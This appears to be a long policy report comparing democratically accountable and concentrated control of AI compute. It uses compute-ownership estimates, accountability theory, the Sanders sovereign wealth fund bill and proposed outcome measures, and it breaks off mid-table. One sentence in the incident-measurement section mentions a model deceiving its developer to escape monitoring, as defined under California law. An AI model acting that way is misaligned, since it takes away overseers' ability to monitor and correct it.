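# Does democratically accountable control of AI compute yield better outcomes than concentrated control?

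## AI compute and who controls it today

AI compute consists of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the data centres that house those chips. The chips developed from graphics processors, which researchers began using for AI in the early 2010s. A large data centre now holds hundreds of thousands of them. Five American technology companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute. A few developers, some of which rent computing power from those five companies, use much of the world's supply to build the most capable models. Voters and legislatures have little direct say in how it is used, and people who study the subject disagree about whether they should have more.

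### Training a model and running it

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, along with skilled people to combine them. During training, which produces the model, chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Using the finished model to compute an answer to a question is called inference.

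One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular products answer billions of questions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference, which means running trained models. The balance differs between companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry. Most of the research half probably went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can move much of its capacity between these uses, so it has to choose between better models later and more service now.

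AI chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

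### Why compute can be governed

Sastry and colleagues gave the standard account of why anyone who wants to steer AI might start with the chips, citing four properties of the chips.

Compute is detectable because frontier work needs thousands of chips in one place, with the power and cooling to match, and a site that large is hard to hide for long. The largest known AI data centre in mid-2026 was Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Compute is also countable, since chips have published specifications that a regulator can add up. Owners can lock others out and sellers can refuse to ship, which makes compute excludable. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

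The last property is a short supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia dominates chip design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of a world total of roughly 20 million.

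AI's other inputs are harder to control than compute. Algorithms, datasets and trained models are easy to copy, and talent is difficult even to measure. Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling compute therefore offers visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build, and when) and enforcement (ensuring compliance with rules).

They also identify limits to controlling AI through compute. A single copy of a trained model can run on a few chips, so once its weights leak or its developer publishes them, control of data centres does little to contain it. Small specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Control over compute is therefore mostly control over developing the largest models and serving models to large numbers of users.

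The argument also doesn't settle who should govern compute, since an elected regulator, an autocrat or a chief executive could use a chokepoint equally well. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for company executives as well as governments, and they list the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposals.

### Owning, renting and deciding

Owning AI chips, renting them, and deciding how to use them are different things, though newspaper accounts often conflate them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google rents chips to Anthropic even though its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, competes with Anthropic and cannot use those chips while Anthropic is renting them.

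Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own models. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it, and part of its successor Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

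The company that decides how chips are used can also be neither their owner nor their renter. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, using chips that OpenAI neither rents nor directs. OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, though until April 2026 it received a share of the revenue from them. Ownership itself can be unclear, because outside investors part-own some data centres through joint ventures and lenders hold others as collateral.

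### The latest figures

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates, the latest available. These companies are called hyperscalers because they own data centres on the largest scale. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or some five million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. Meta held about a tenth.

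Use looks different. Epoch AI published these estimates for the five largest American developers in September 2026:

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
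| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation. The share is uncertain because chips take weeks or months to install, and probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. All five developers together probably used less than half of the compute in operation. Adding the ownership and use figures would count many chips twice, since most of the compute OpenAI uses is already included under Microsoft and Oracle.

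Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies rapidly expanded their share of total performance as the machines turned from scientific tools into industrial ones, while the share held by governments and universities, once much larger, shrank.

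These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, more than half of the world's compute in December 2026 was probably sold after the date of the 71% figure. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) provides a rough check, reporting that the 60-odd largest sites, some still under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the deployed total. That implies a total of around 44 million, more than twice the number sold by the end of 2025.

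It is hard to tell whether ownership has become more or less concentrated since then. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales slipped in the quarter to January 2026, but the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. Some companies that rent compute want to own it. "The labs are becoming hyperscalers," according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it plans to buy Google's chips, and that Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing roughly $400 billion of commitments tied to them.

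Use of AI compute may concentrate faster than ownership. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

### How the estimates are made, and what they miss

No company publishes a full inventory of its chips, so all of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI bases its ownership figures on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides among them, and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. It then adds all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which raises the combined share from roughly 55% to 71%. The analysts' breakdowns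 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the shares for most of 2025 are partly extrapolated.

Among the estimates of how much compute each company uses, OpenAI's is the most reliable. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips based on what Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill produced nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. Anthropic's estimate is much less reliable because it is based on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of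 its business.

The ownership data also omit chips smuggled into China and Nvidia's unsold inventory, and they group a significant minority of the world's compute into an "Other" category with no named owner. The category for Chinese companies does not show how much the Chinese state owns.

The unit also measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. It ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agents grew 4.6× while raw compute grew 2.6×. These limitations don't put the broad picture in doubt, but they mean that a difference of a few percentage points between two companies, or between two years, may not be real.

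### The decisions that control carries

Control over compute matters because of the decisions that come with it. There are five main ones.

- What to train. The same chips can build a general-purpose model, sharpen the ranking of advertisements or run scientific experiments. Outside estimates put Meta's split between frontier AI and its recommendation systems at about half and half in mid-2025, before the company shifted its priorities towards the former.
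- Who gets access, both to the chips and to the finished models. SpaceX chose to rent to a rival. The compute available to academics has grown far more slowly than industry's, and many professors have moved to companies as a result.
- At what price. The cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the likeliest cause. Smaller tenants face the same market.
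- With what safeguards: which tests a model must pass before release, which requests it should refuse, and how well its developer protects the weights from theft. Before a reporting rule of October 2023, the American government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did.
- When to stop a training run, withdraw a model or cut off a customer. A developer can halt its own work, and whoever operates the data centre can switch off the machines. Sastry and colleagues also discuss arrangements under which a risky training run would need several parties to agree.

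Private companies make most decisions about AI compute today, within legal limits. Chip owners decide who can rent their chips and at what price, while developers decide what to build and how much care to take. Governments influence both groups through export controls, subsidies and reporting rules, and several also fund public computing facilities.

### The question, and why people disagree

The question is whether AI compute would produce better outcomes if citizens or their representatives could overrule or remove those who control it than if it were controlled by a small group that outsiders could not easily overrule or replace.

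Part of the disagreement comes from the stakes. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window in which to pull ahead. This view can support an argument against public oversight, because slower construction could make democracies miss the window, or an argument for it, because leaving so much power to a few unelected people could do more harm than the delay. Critics of licensing large amounts of compute add that it might shut out competitors or come under the influence of the firms it is supposed to restrain.

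The rest of the disagreement is partly about what "concentrated" means. It can refer to how many parties are in control, who owns the machines, or whether anyone can overrule the people in charge, and these vary independently. Ten more hyperscalers would spread ownership without giving voters any say. A state that owned every chip could be accountable to no one, while private companies that owned them all could still be subject to a regulator with the power to shut down a training run.

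## The arrangements being compared

Control of AI compute can be both democratic and concentrated, because how many parties are in charge, whether the public can overrule them and who owns the machines can combine in different ways.

### Number, ownership and the power to overrule

A single public agency that ran all of a country's AI compute and answered to parliament would be highly concentrated and accountable. A military project that reported only to an autocrat would be concentrated and unaccountable. Fifty private owners without a regulator would be dispersed and unaccountable, but the same owners would be accountable under a regulator that could shut them down.

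Owners do not always have control. The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that large listed companies have many shareholders, but their managers hold most of the real power. Founders can also keep control through shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, is Meta's controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Under state ownership, too, a small political elite can run "collective" property for its own benefit if the state is not democratic.

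The number of parties in control depends on which activity one counts. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, separates developing models, providing AI services and controlling what the systems do. A few companies might build the models, while many others host them and millions of users direct them. One reader objected that whoever holds the hardware can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon has the final say over its servers but needs its customers' money, and that contracts could also bind such hosts. In ordinary business, then, the customer decides what the chips do, but in a serious conflict the owner decides unless a court or regulator intervenes.

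This report compares accountable control, in which the public or its representatives can intervene, with concentrated control, in which a small group decides and outsiders cannot easily intervene. A single agency overseen by a parliament counts as accountable control, even if few people run it. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly enough to test. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

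Suppose a developer must send a regulator its safety test results. The regulator asks why the developer released a model that failed one of the tests, finds the answer inadequate, and orders the developer to withdraw the model. This example has all three parts of accountability. If the regulator could only read the results, the developer would be reporting to it without being accountable to it. Sanctions can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

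Publishing information helps with accountability but isn't enough, because it doesn't oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise what is published. Consultation isn't enough either, because it gives people a say before a decision without making the decision-maker justify it afterwards. Bovens also treats control as broader than accountability, since a government can direct an agency by orders or money without asking it to explain itself.

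Google once tried to set up an outside ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described the attempt in an interview that Andy Masley quotes in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* The nine members could not impose sanctions or block a technology, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. A dispute over one member's views led to resignations within days of the announcement. Google then gave up on the board, and nobody outside the company could make it try again.

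Public bodies can answer to voters and their representatives, courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups, among others. AI companies already answer to courts and shareholders. Their control of compute is democratically accountable only if a chain of accountability also leads back to voters. For example, a company might answer to a regulator, the regulator to a minister, and the minister to an elected parliament.

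The chain can fail when too many people contribute to a decision, because outsiders cannot work out who was responsible. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". AI compute is prone to it because a chip owner, a cloud company, a developer and a customer may all contribute to the same harm. Dispersing control can therefore make accountability harder. The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) relies on similar reasoning about government, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that several executives tend to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

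### The main forms

Most proposals for controlling AI compute take one of seven forms, or combine them.

| Form | Who decides | Who can stop them | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Executives and controlling shareholders | Other shareholders, if they have enough votes; courts, if the company breaks the law | Replacing directors; lawsuits |
| Regulated private ownership | Executives, within legal limits | A regulator that answers to elected politicians | Licences, fines, orders to halt a training run or withdraw a model |
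| Public equity stake | Executives and a board with public representatives | Whoever votes the public's shares, if the stake is large enough | Electing directors; blocking major proposals |
| Publicly owned utility | Managers under a public board | The legislature or local council | Replacing the board; changing its budget, prices or access rules |
| State project under executive control | Officials who report to the head of government | The head of government; the legislature, if it knows enough | Dismissal; refusing money |
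| Multinational consortium | A council of member governments | Member governments, and their parliaments indirectly | Council votes; withholding money; leaving |
| User-governed commons | The members who use or supply the resource | The members themselves | Changing the rules; penalties; exclusion |

An arrangement's name is a poor guide to how well its checks work. A regulator without technical staff may never issue an order, and a legislature cannot question a project kept secret from it.

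A publicly owned utility would sell or allocate computing time on published terms. Furendal discusses a similar arrangement, the "public option", in which a government offers an AI product at a fixed price alongside private ones. CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, is also similar.

The usual models for a state project are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. For a consortium, they are CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Intelsat (the international satellite organisation). Some analysts have examined the idea of a single Western AI project, which could take either form depending on whether one president or several governments could dismiss its head.

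The commons is the least familiar of the seven arrangements. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for long periods without privatising them or handing them to the state. The communities that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, their own monitors and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. Most people affected by the rules could also help change them, which sets a commons apart from a company or a regulator.

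Garrido-Merchán counts two public computing programmes, the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, as examples of compute held in common. These programmes seem more like public agencies, because a researcher who wins time on a public machine can use it but cannot change its rules. The BigScience collaboration, which produced openly licensed language models, is closer to a commons, but it trained them on supercomputer time granted by public bodies. Frontier compute would be much harder to run as a commons, because members cannot use the same chip at once and few groups of users could pay for a $35 billion campus.

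### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It is still a useful test case because it specifies who would hold the public's shares, who would appoint those holders and what the holders could do.

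The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in newly issued stock. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, leaving existing shareholders with half of the company. The new shares would match the old ones class by class, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. Whenever the company issued more shares later, including to its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

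The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover companies that own compute as well as developers that rent it. Companies with other lines of business, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations. The separated businesses could not share directors or have joint ventures with each other.

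A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists submitted by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would submit lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

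The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. These representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

Under the bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and the initial payment would be more than $1,000 a person. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Deciding how to spend this money would not give elected representatives any say over how the chips are used.

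#### Which decisions it would make accountable

Sanders said of the commissioners that "the decisions they make will be accountable to the public." That requires companies to answer to the commission and the commission to answer to the public.

The strength of the first link would depend on the decision. With half of all votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of the shares, and it could often win when other shareholders did not vote. Its directors could oppose a merger, refuse money for a new data centre, or insist on safety tests before the company released a model.

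But a veto works only on decisions that come to a vote. Executives usually decide for themselves what to charge, which customers get scarce chips, which experiments to run and whether to pause a training run. The commission could change those decisions by setting company policy or replacing the executives, but either would need a board majority. If the board split evenly, the executives would carry on.

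Another clause forbids the commission to vote its shares in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. Sanders's Senate office writes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, but making them all slow down together might break this rule. American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that representatives with identical goals on every board would end up coordinating the companies anyway. The bill doesn't specify whether a common safety standard would count as coordination.

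The bill would also concentrate control in one respect. The same owner would hold half of each rival company and have representatives on the boards of both the chip owners and the developers that rent from them.

The second link, from the commission to the public, is weaker. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the main positions it had taken. This would inform the public, but the bill does not require the commission to give reasons. Voters could not remove a commissioner, and the president could do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

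Eleven days after Sanders released the text, the Supreme Court struck down the same wording in the law on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. It is uncertain whether that would apply to Sanders's commission, because the Court relied on the trade commission's power to make binding rules, judge cases and bring lawsuits, whereas the new commission would mostly vote shares. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on the same day because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Sanders's commission would be new, so it could not easily claim such a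 tradition.

If commissioners lost their protection from dismissal, the president could fire any who voted the wrong way, and so gain power over half the votes in every large AI company. The majority's opinion treats that kind of arrangement as accountable because officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people. But an election is a crude way to penalize a decision about AI compute, because voters judge a whole term at once and a second-term president does not face them again.

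Congress could still limit a president's influence by other means, and the Congressional Research Service mentions supermajority voting as one. If the commission needed five votes out of seven to act, the largest party would have to persuade at least one commissioner from outside the party, and decisions would take longer.

### The Trump administration's interest in stakes

President Donald Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss the idea, and that "pieces could be given to the American public". By American Action Forum's count, his administration already held stakes in more than a dozen companies. The first was a "golden share" in US Steel, a kind of share that usually carries special veto rights.

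OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) indicated that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had not discussed a stake with the White House. Trump was still noncommittal in October, telling TIME magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

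Like the Sanders bill, these ideas would give the public shares, but they would do much less to make decisions accountable. An ordinary 5% holding cannot block anything by itself. It would mainly give the public a share of the profits.

A small stake could still bring less visible influence, since the government also regulates these companies and buys from them. American Action Forum predicts that suppliers would start to compete on "who has the best relationship with the White House", and that companies would use the government's board seat to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Such lobbying is a form of capture, in which an institution meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it oversees. Outsiders would find either problem hard to detect if the White House voted the shares itself and had no duty to publish its votes.

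### Does accountability need public ownership?

Furendal makes a qualified case for collective ownership of AI companies. One common argument for it is that the companies built their models from data that humanity produced together. Furendal concludes that this justifies sharing the proceeds, which taxes could do without changing who owns the companies. A second argument, which draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, is that if democracy is right for governing a state, it is also right for governing large companies whose decisions affect everyone. Regulation lets citizens react to those decisions, while ownership would let their representatives take part in making them.

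Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private power threatens democratic institutions. A very rich AI company can lobby legislators, or threaten to move its investment elsewhere, until the rules suit it. Regulation may then fail because the company has become stronger than its regulator. This is a serious argument, but a company strong enough to defeat regulation might also defeat a law that takes half of its shares. Collective ownership would have to come earlier, while companies were weaker and the need for it was harder to prove.

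Adam Thierer rejects public ownership altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He uses "nationalisation" to cover equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright government ownership. In his view, markets discover which ideas work because companies try out rival ones and customers respond. He argues that a government that co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that its choices would be political.

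Furendal replies to this kind of objection that private innovation has long depended on public research, and that citizens should be able to decide how fast the technology advances. This answers the claim that only private companies can innovate, but it answers Thierer's point about information less fully, since a public owner with a stake in every company would have a reason to protect its existing investments from newcomers. Thierer's argument still leaves room for some forms of accountable control. He would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, and a regulator that answers to elected politicians is one such form.

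Some socialists doubt that public ownership would be enough. *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, ran several responses to Sanders's plan, including two that called for nationalising AI companies. The economist Cecilia Rikap replied that ownership is not control, and that American nationalisation would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, also in *Jacobin*, agrees that public ownership guarantees nothing, and argues that under the current administration nationalisation alone would deepen AI's worst harms. The article proposes giving decision-making power to the people AI affects, workers above all, rather than leaving it to elected officials.

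The essay is right that a transfer of shares does not show who will decide. In Ostrom's successful communities, everyone knew who belonged. The essay's own solution has no such clear boundary, because AI affects almost everybody to some degree. Someone would first have to decide whose interests counted and how much. Elections settle that crudely, by giving every adult citizen one vote.

Masley instead asks how much a majority should be able to decide. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different values some control over how they are governed, from "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. He suggests that if a town that is 80% Catholic voted on every building, its Muslim minority might never get permission for a mosque. Similarly, he argues that a majority's dislike of chatbots is no reason to take them away from the people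 who use them daily, who make up about a quarter of Americans.

Masley thinks citizens can legitimately demand strong intervention where AI could concentrate power or make very dangerous weapons easy to obtain, because those risks fall on people who never chose them. By that standard, the public would have a good claim to overrule a developer's decision to start a dangerous training run, but a poor claim to decide which opinions its chatbot may express. Data centres are a harder case because their neighbours bear some of the burdens whether or not they use AI. Masley believes these burdens are no greater than those of other industries, but he offers this only as his impression.

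## Measuring outcomes, accountability and error correction

Masley's standard is about when the public has a right to intervene. People who accept that right can still disagree about whether intervention would produce better results. Testing whether it would requires outcome measures on which accountable control could score worse than concentrated control.

### Valuable in itself, or for its results

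The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes two ways of justifying democracy. An instrumental justification compares its outcomes with those of other ways of making decisions, while an intrinsic justification appeals to something valuable in the procedure itself, regardless of its outcomes.

One argument that democracy is valuable in itself is based on liberty. Laws and institutions shape everyone's life, so people govern themselves only if each has an equal say over those laws and institutions, and self-government includes a right to make some bad decisions. The usual objection is that people who lose a vote still have to live under rules that others chose. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his argument on equality instead. He argues that because people disagree about how to organise the society they share, and all of them are biased and fallible, only an equal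 say treats them as equals in a way everyone can recognise. Niko Kolodny adds that unequal power to use force gives some people a higher social status than others.

These arguments are mainly about states, which can coerce people. They would apply to the owners of AI compute only if those owners had similar power over people who could not avoid it. Renting chips to willing customers doesn't seem to give them that kind of power, but running the systems that select people for police surveillance might.

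Pure instrumentalists think only outcomes count. Richard Arneson, for example, argues that power over other people is justified only if it protects their interests or rights. The philosopher Elena Ziliotti observes that many theorists agree outcomes matter but disagree about whether anything else does.

This section tests the instrumental claim that democratically accountable control of AI compute produces better outcomes than concentrated control. If accountable control produced worse outcomes, people who value it for its own sake would not have to change their minds, but they would know what they were giving up.

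### What "better" could mean

Five kinds of outcome matter most in the debate over AI compute, and each has something observable to count.

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Useful output | Results of a stated kind, such as answered questions or research findings, per H100-equivalent per year |
| Access | The hourly price of a chip; the share of applicants who get time; how much the typical user gets |
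| Safety | Serious incidents under one fixed definition, by severity and amount of use |
| Distribution of gains | How much of the benefit goes to owners, workers, customers and taxpayers |
| Abuse of power | Independently confirmed cases in which those in control used compute against critics, rivals or voters |

Dividing output by compute prevents an arrangement from looking better just because it has more chips. But the choice of output can decide the result, since counting revenue would favour companies and counting published papers would favour universities. Citations are a common proxy for the value of research, but their relationship to compute is unclear. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws its conclusion from papers at leading conferences on language processing, but it cites earlier work by Hao and colleagues that linked researchers' computing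 resources to citations.

The price of access is fairly easy to observe, but breadth is harder to measure because the number of users can grow while a few of them keep most of the compute. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found that the number of countries on the Top500 list of supercomputers rose sharply until the mid-2010s and settled at 56, yet the top four still had 74% of the listed capacity in 2023. Similarly, the American programme ACCESS, which allocates computing time to researchers, has served more than 2,000 institutions, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). But industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. The amount a typical user gets is therefore as important as the number of users.

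Serious incidents are hard to count because they are hard to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, also covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But it covers the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A theft with no known victims would therefore not be counted under either law. Sidhu and colleagues also found no agreement on whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people in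 many places, is one incident or many.

Even with a single definition, the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to report. Howell, Burns and colleagues analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly higher or lower death rates. Hospitals tended to report more incidents if their staff said that management encouraged reporting, and fewer if they punished staff over incidents. These correlations were weak, but Hutchinson, Young and colleagues had also found that higher reporting rates went with a more positive safety culture. If accountable control made AI companies more open, recorded incidents could rise while actual harm fell. Deaths and long outages are safer to compare than total reports because they are harder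 to hide.

Measuring the distribution of gains from AI requires counting more than income. For example, a free chatbot benefits its users without raising anyone's wages, and cheaper services benefit customers but reduce profits. The Sanders fund's payments to Americans would directly change the distribution of gains, but they would not by themselves make AI safer or more useful.

Abuse of power is the hardest outcome to measure, because the people responsible often control the records. Official growth figures show how much governments can distort such records. Martinez (2021), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported economic growth with the growth of their lights at night, which governments can't easily fake. The results suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.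 The overstatement was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. Martinez explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocratic governments inflated their figures for public investment and government consumption, but not for trade, which other countries could check.

The same problem would affect any comparison that relied on self-reports from the controllers of compute. An unaccountable arrangement could look safer and more productive simply because nobody could correct its figures. Rental prices, electricity use and court records are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

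### Measuring accountability separately

Counting accountability itself as a good outcome would bias the comparison toward accountable control. Some definitions of accountability make this mistake by including good outcomes. Bovens cites O'Connell, who considers accountability present when public services are good, cheap and courteous. Under that definition, no evidence could show that an accountable service was bad.

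Bovens's narrower definition avoids the problem because it doesn't assume any particular result. An analyst can check whether outsiders are able to learn, question and sanction, and whether they ever have. Researchers have mostly studied whether outsiders can learn, by looking for rules that require disclosure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compiled 105 records on serious-incident reporting, of which only 27 were provisions that required or recommended some kind of report. The other 78 recorded that no such provision existed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. These counts of rules and institutions show what outsiders are entitled to learn, but not whether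 companies actually disclose it.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its models. Cheap computing time for universities is therefore both an outcome in itself and a means of holding companies to account. An analyst should record it as both but count its benefits only once.

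More accountability does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. Bovens describes "accountability excesses", in which accountability mechanisms accumulate until they become dysfunctional. For example, a developer that had to satisfy six regulators might be highly accountable but produce very little.

### Time to correction

Correctability connects accountability to outcomes, because outsiders who can question and remove those in control may be able to shorten the life of a mistake. The economist Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay in responding to an economic disturbance into the time it takes to recognise the need for action, to act, and for the action to work. The same division applies to an error in the use of compute, with an extra term for people who know about the error and refuse to correct it:

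Time to correction = detection + decision + reversal + (chance of refusal × time to replace those in charge)

Detection is the time from the start of a harmful error until those in charge know about it. Decision is the time they then take to choose a response, and reversal is the time from that choice until the harm stops. The last term is the delay caused by refusal, averaged over all errors. If those in charge refuse to correct one error in ten, and replacing them takes 500 days, refusal adds an average of 50 days per error.

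#### An illustrative example

Suppose executives run Arrangement A and can act within a day, but are hard to remove. Arrangement B has outside inspectors, slower procedures and managers who are easier to replace. All the numbers are invented for illustration and based on the assumption that inspectors find errors sooner, which would need its own evidence.

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
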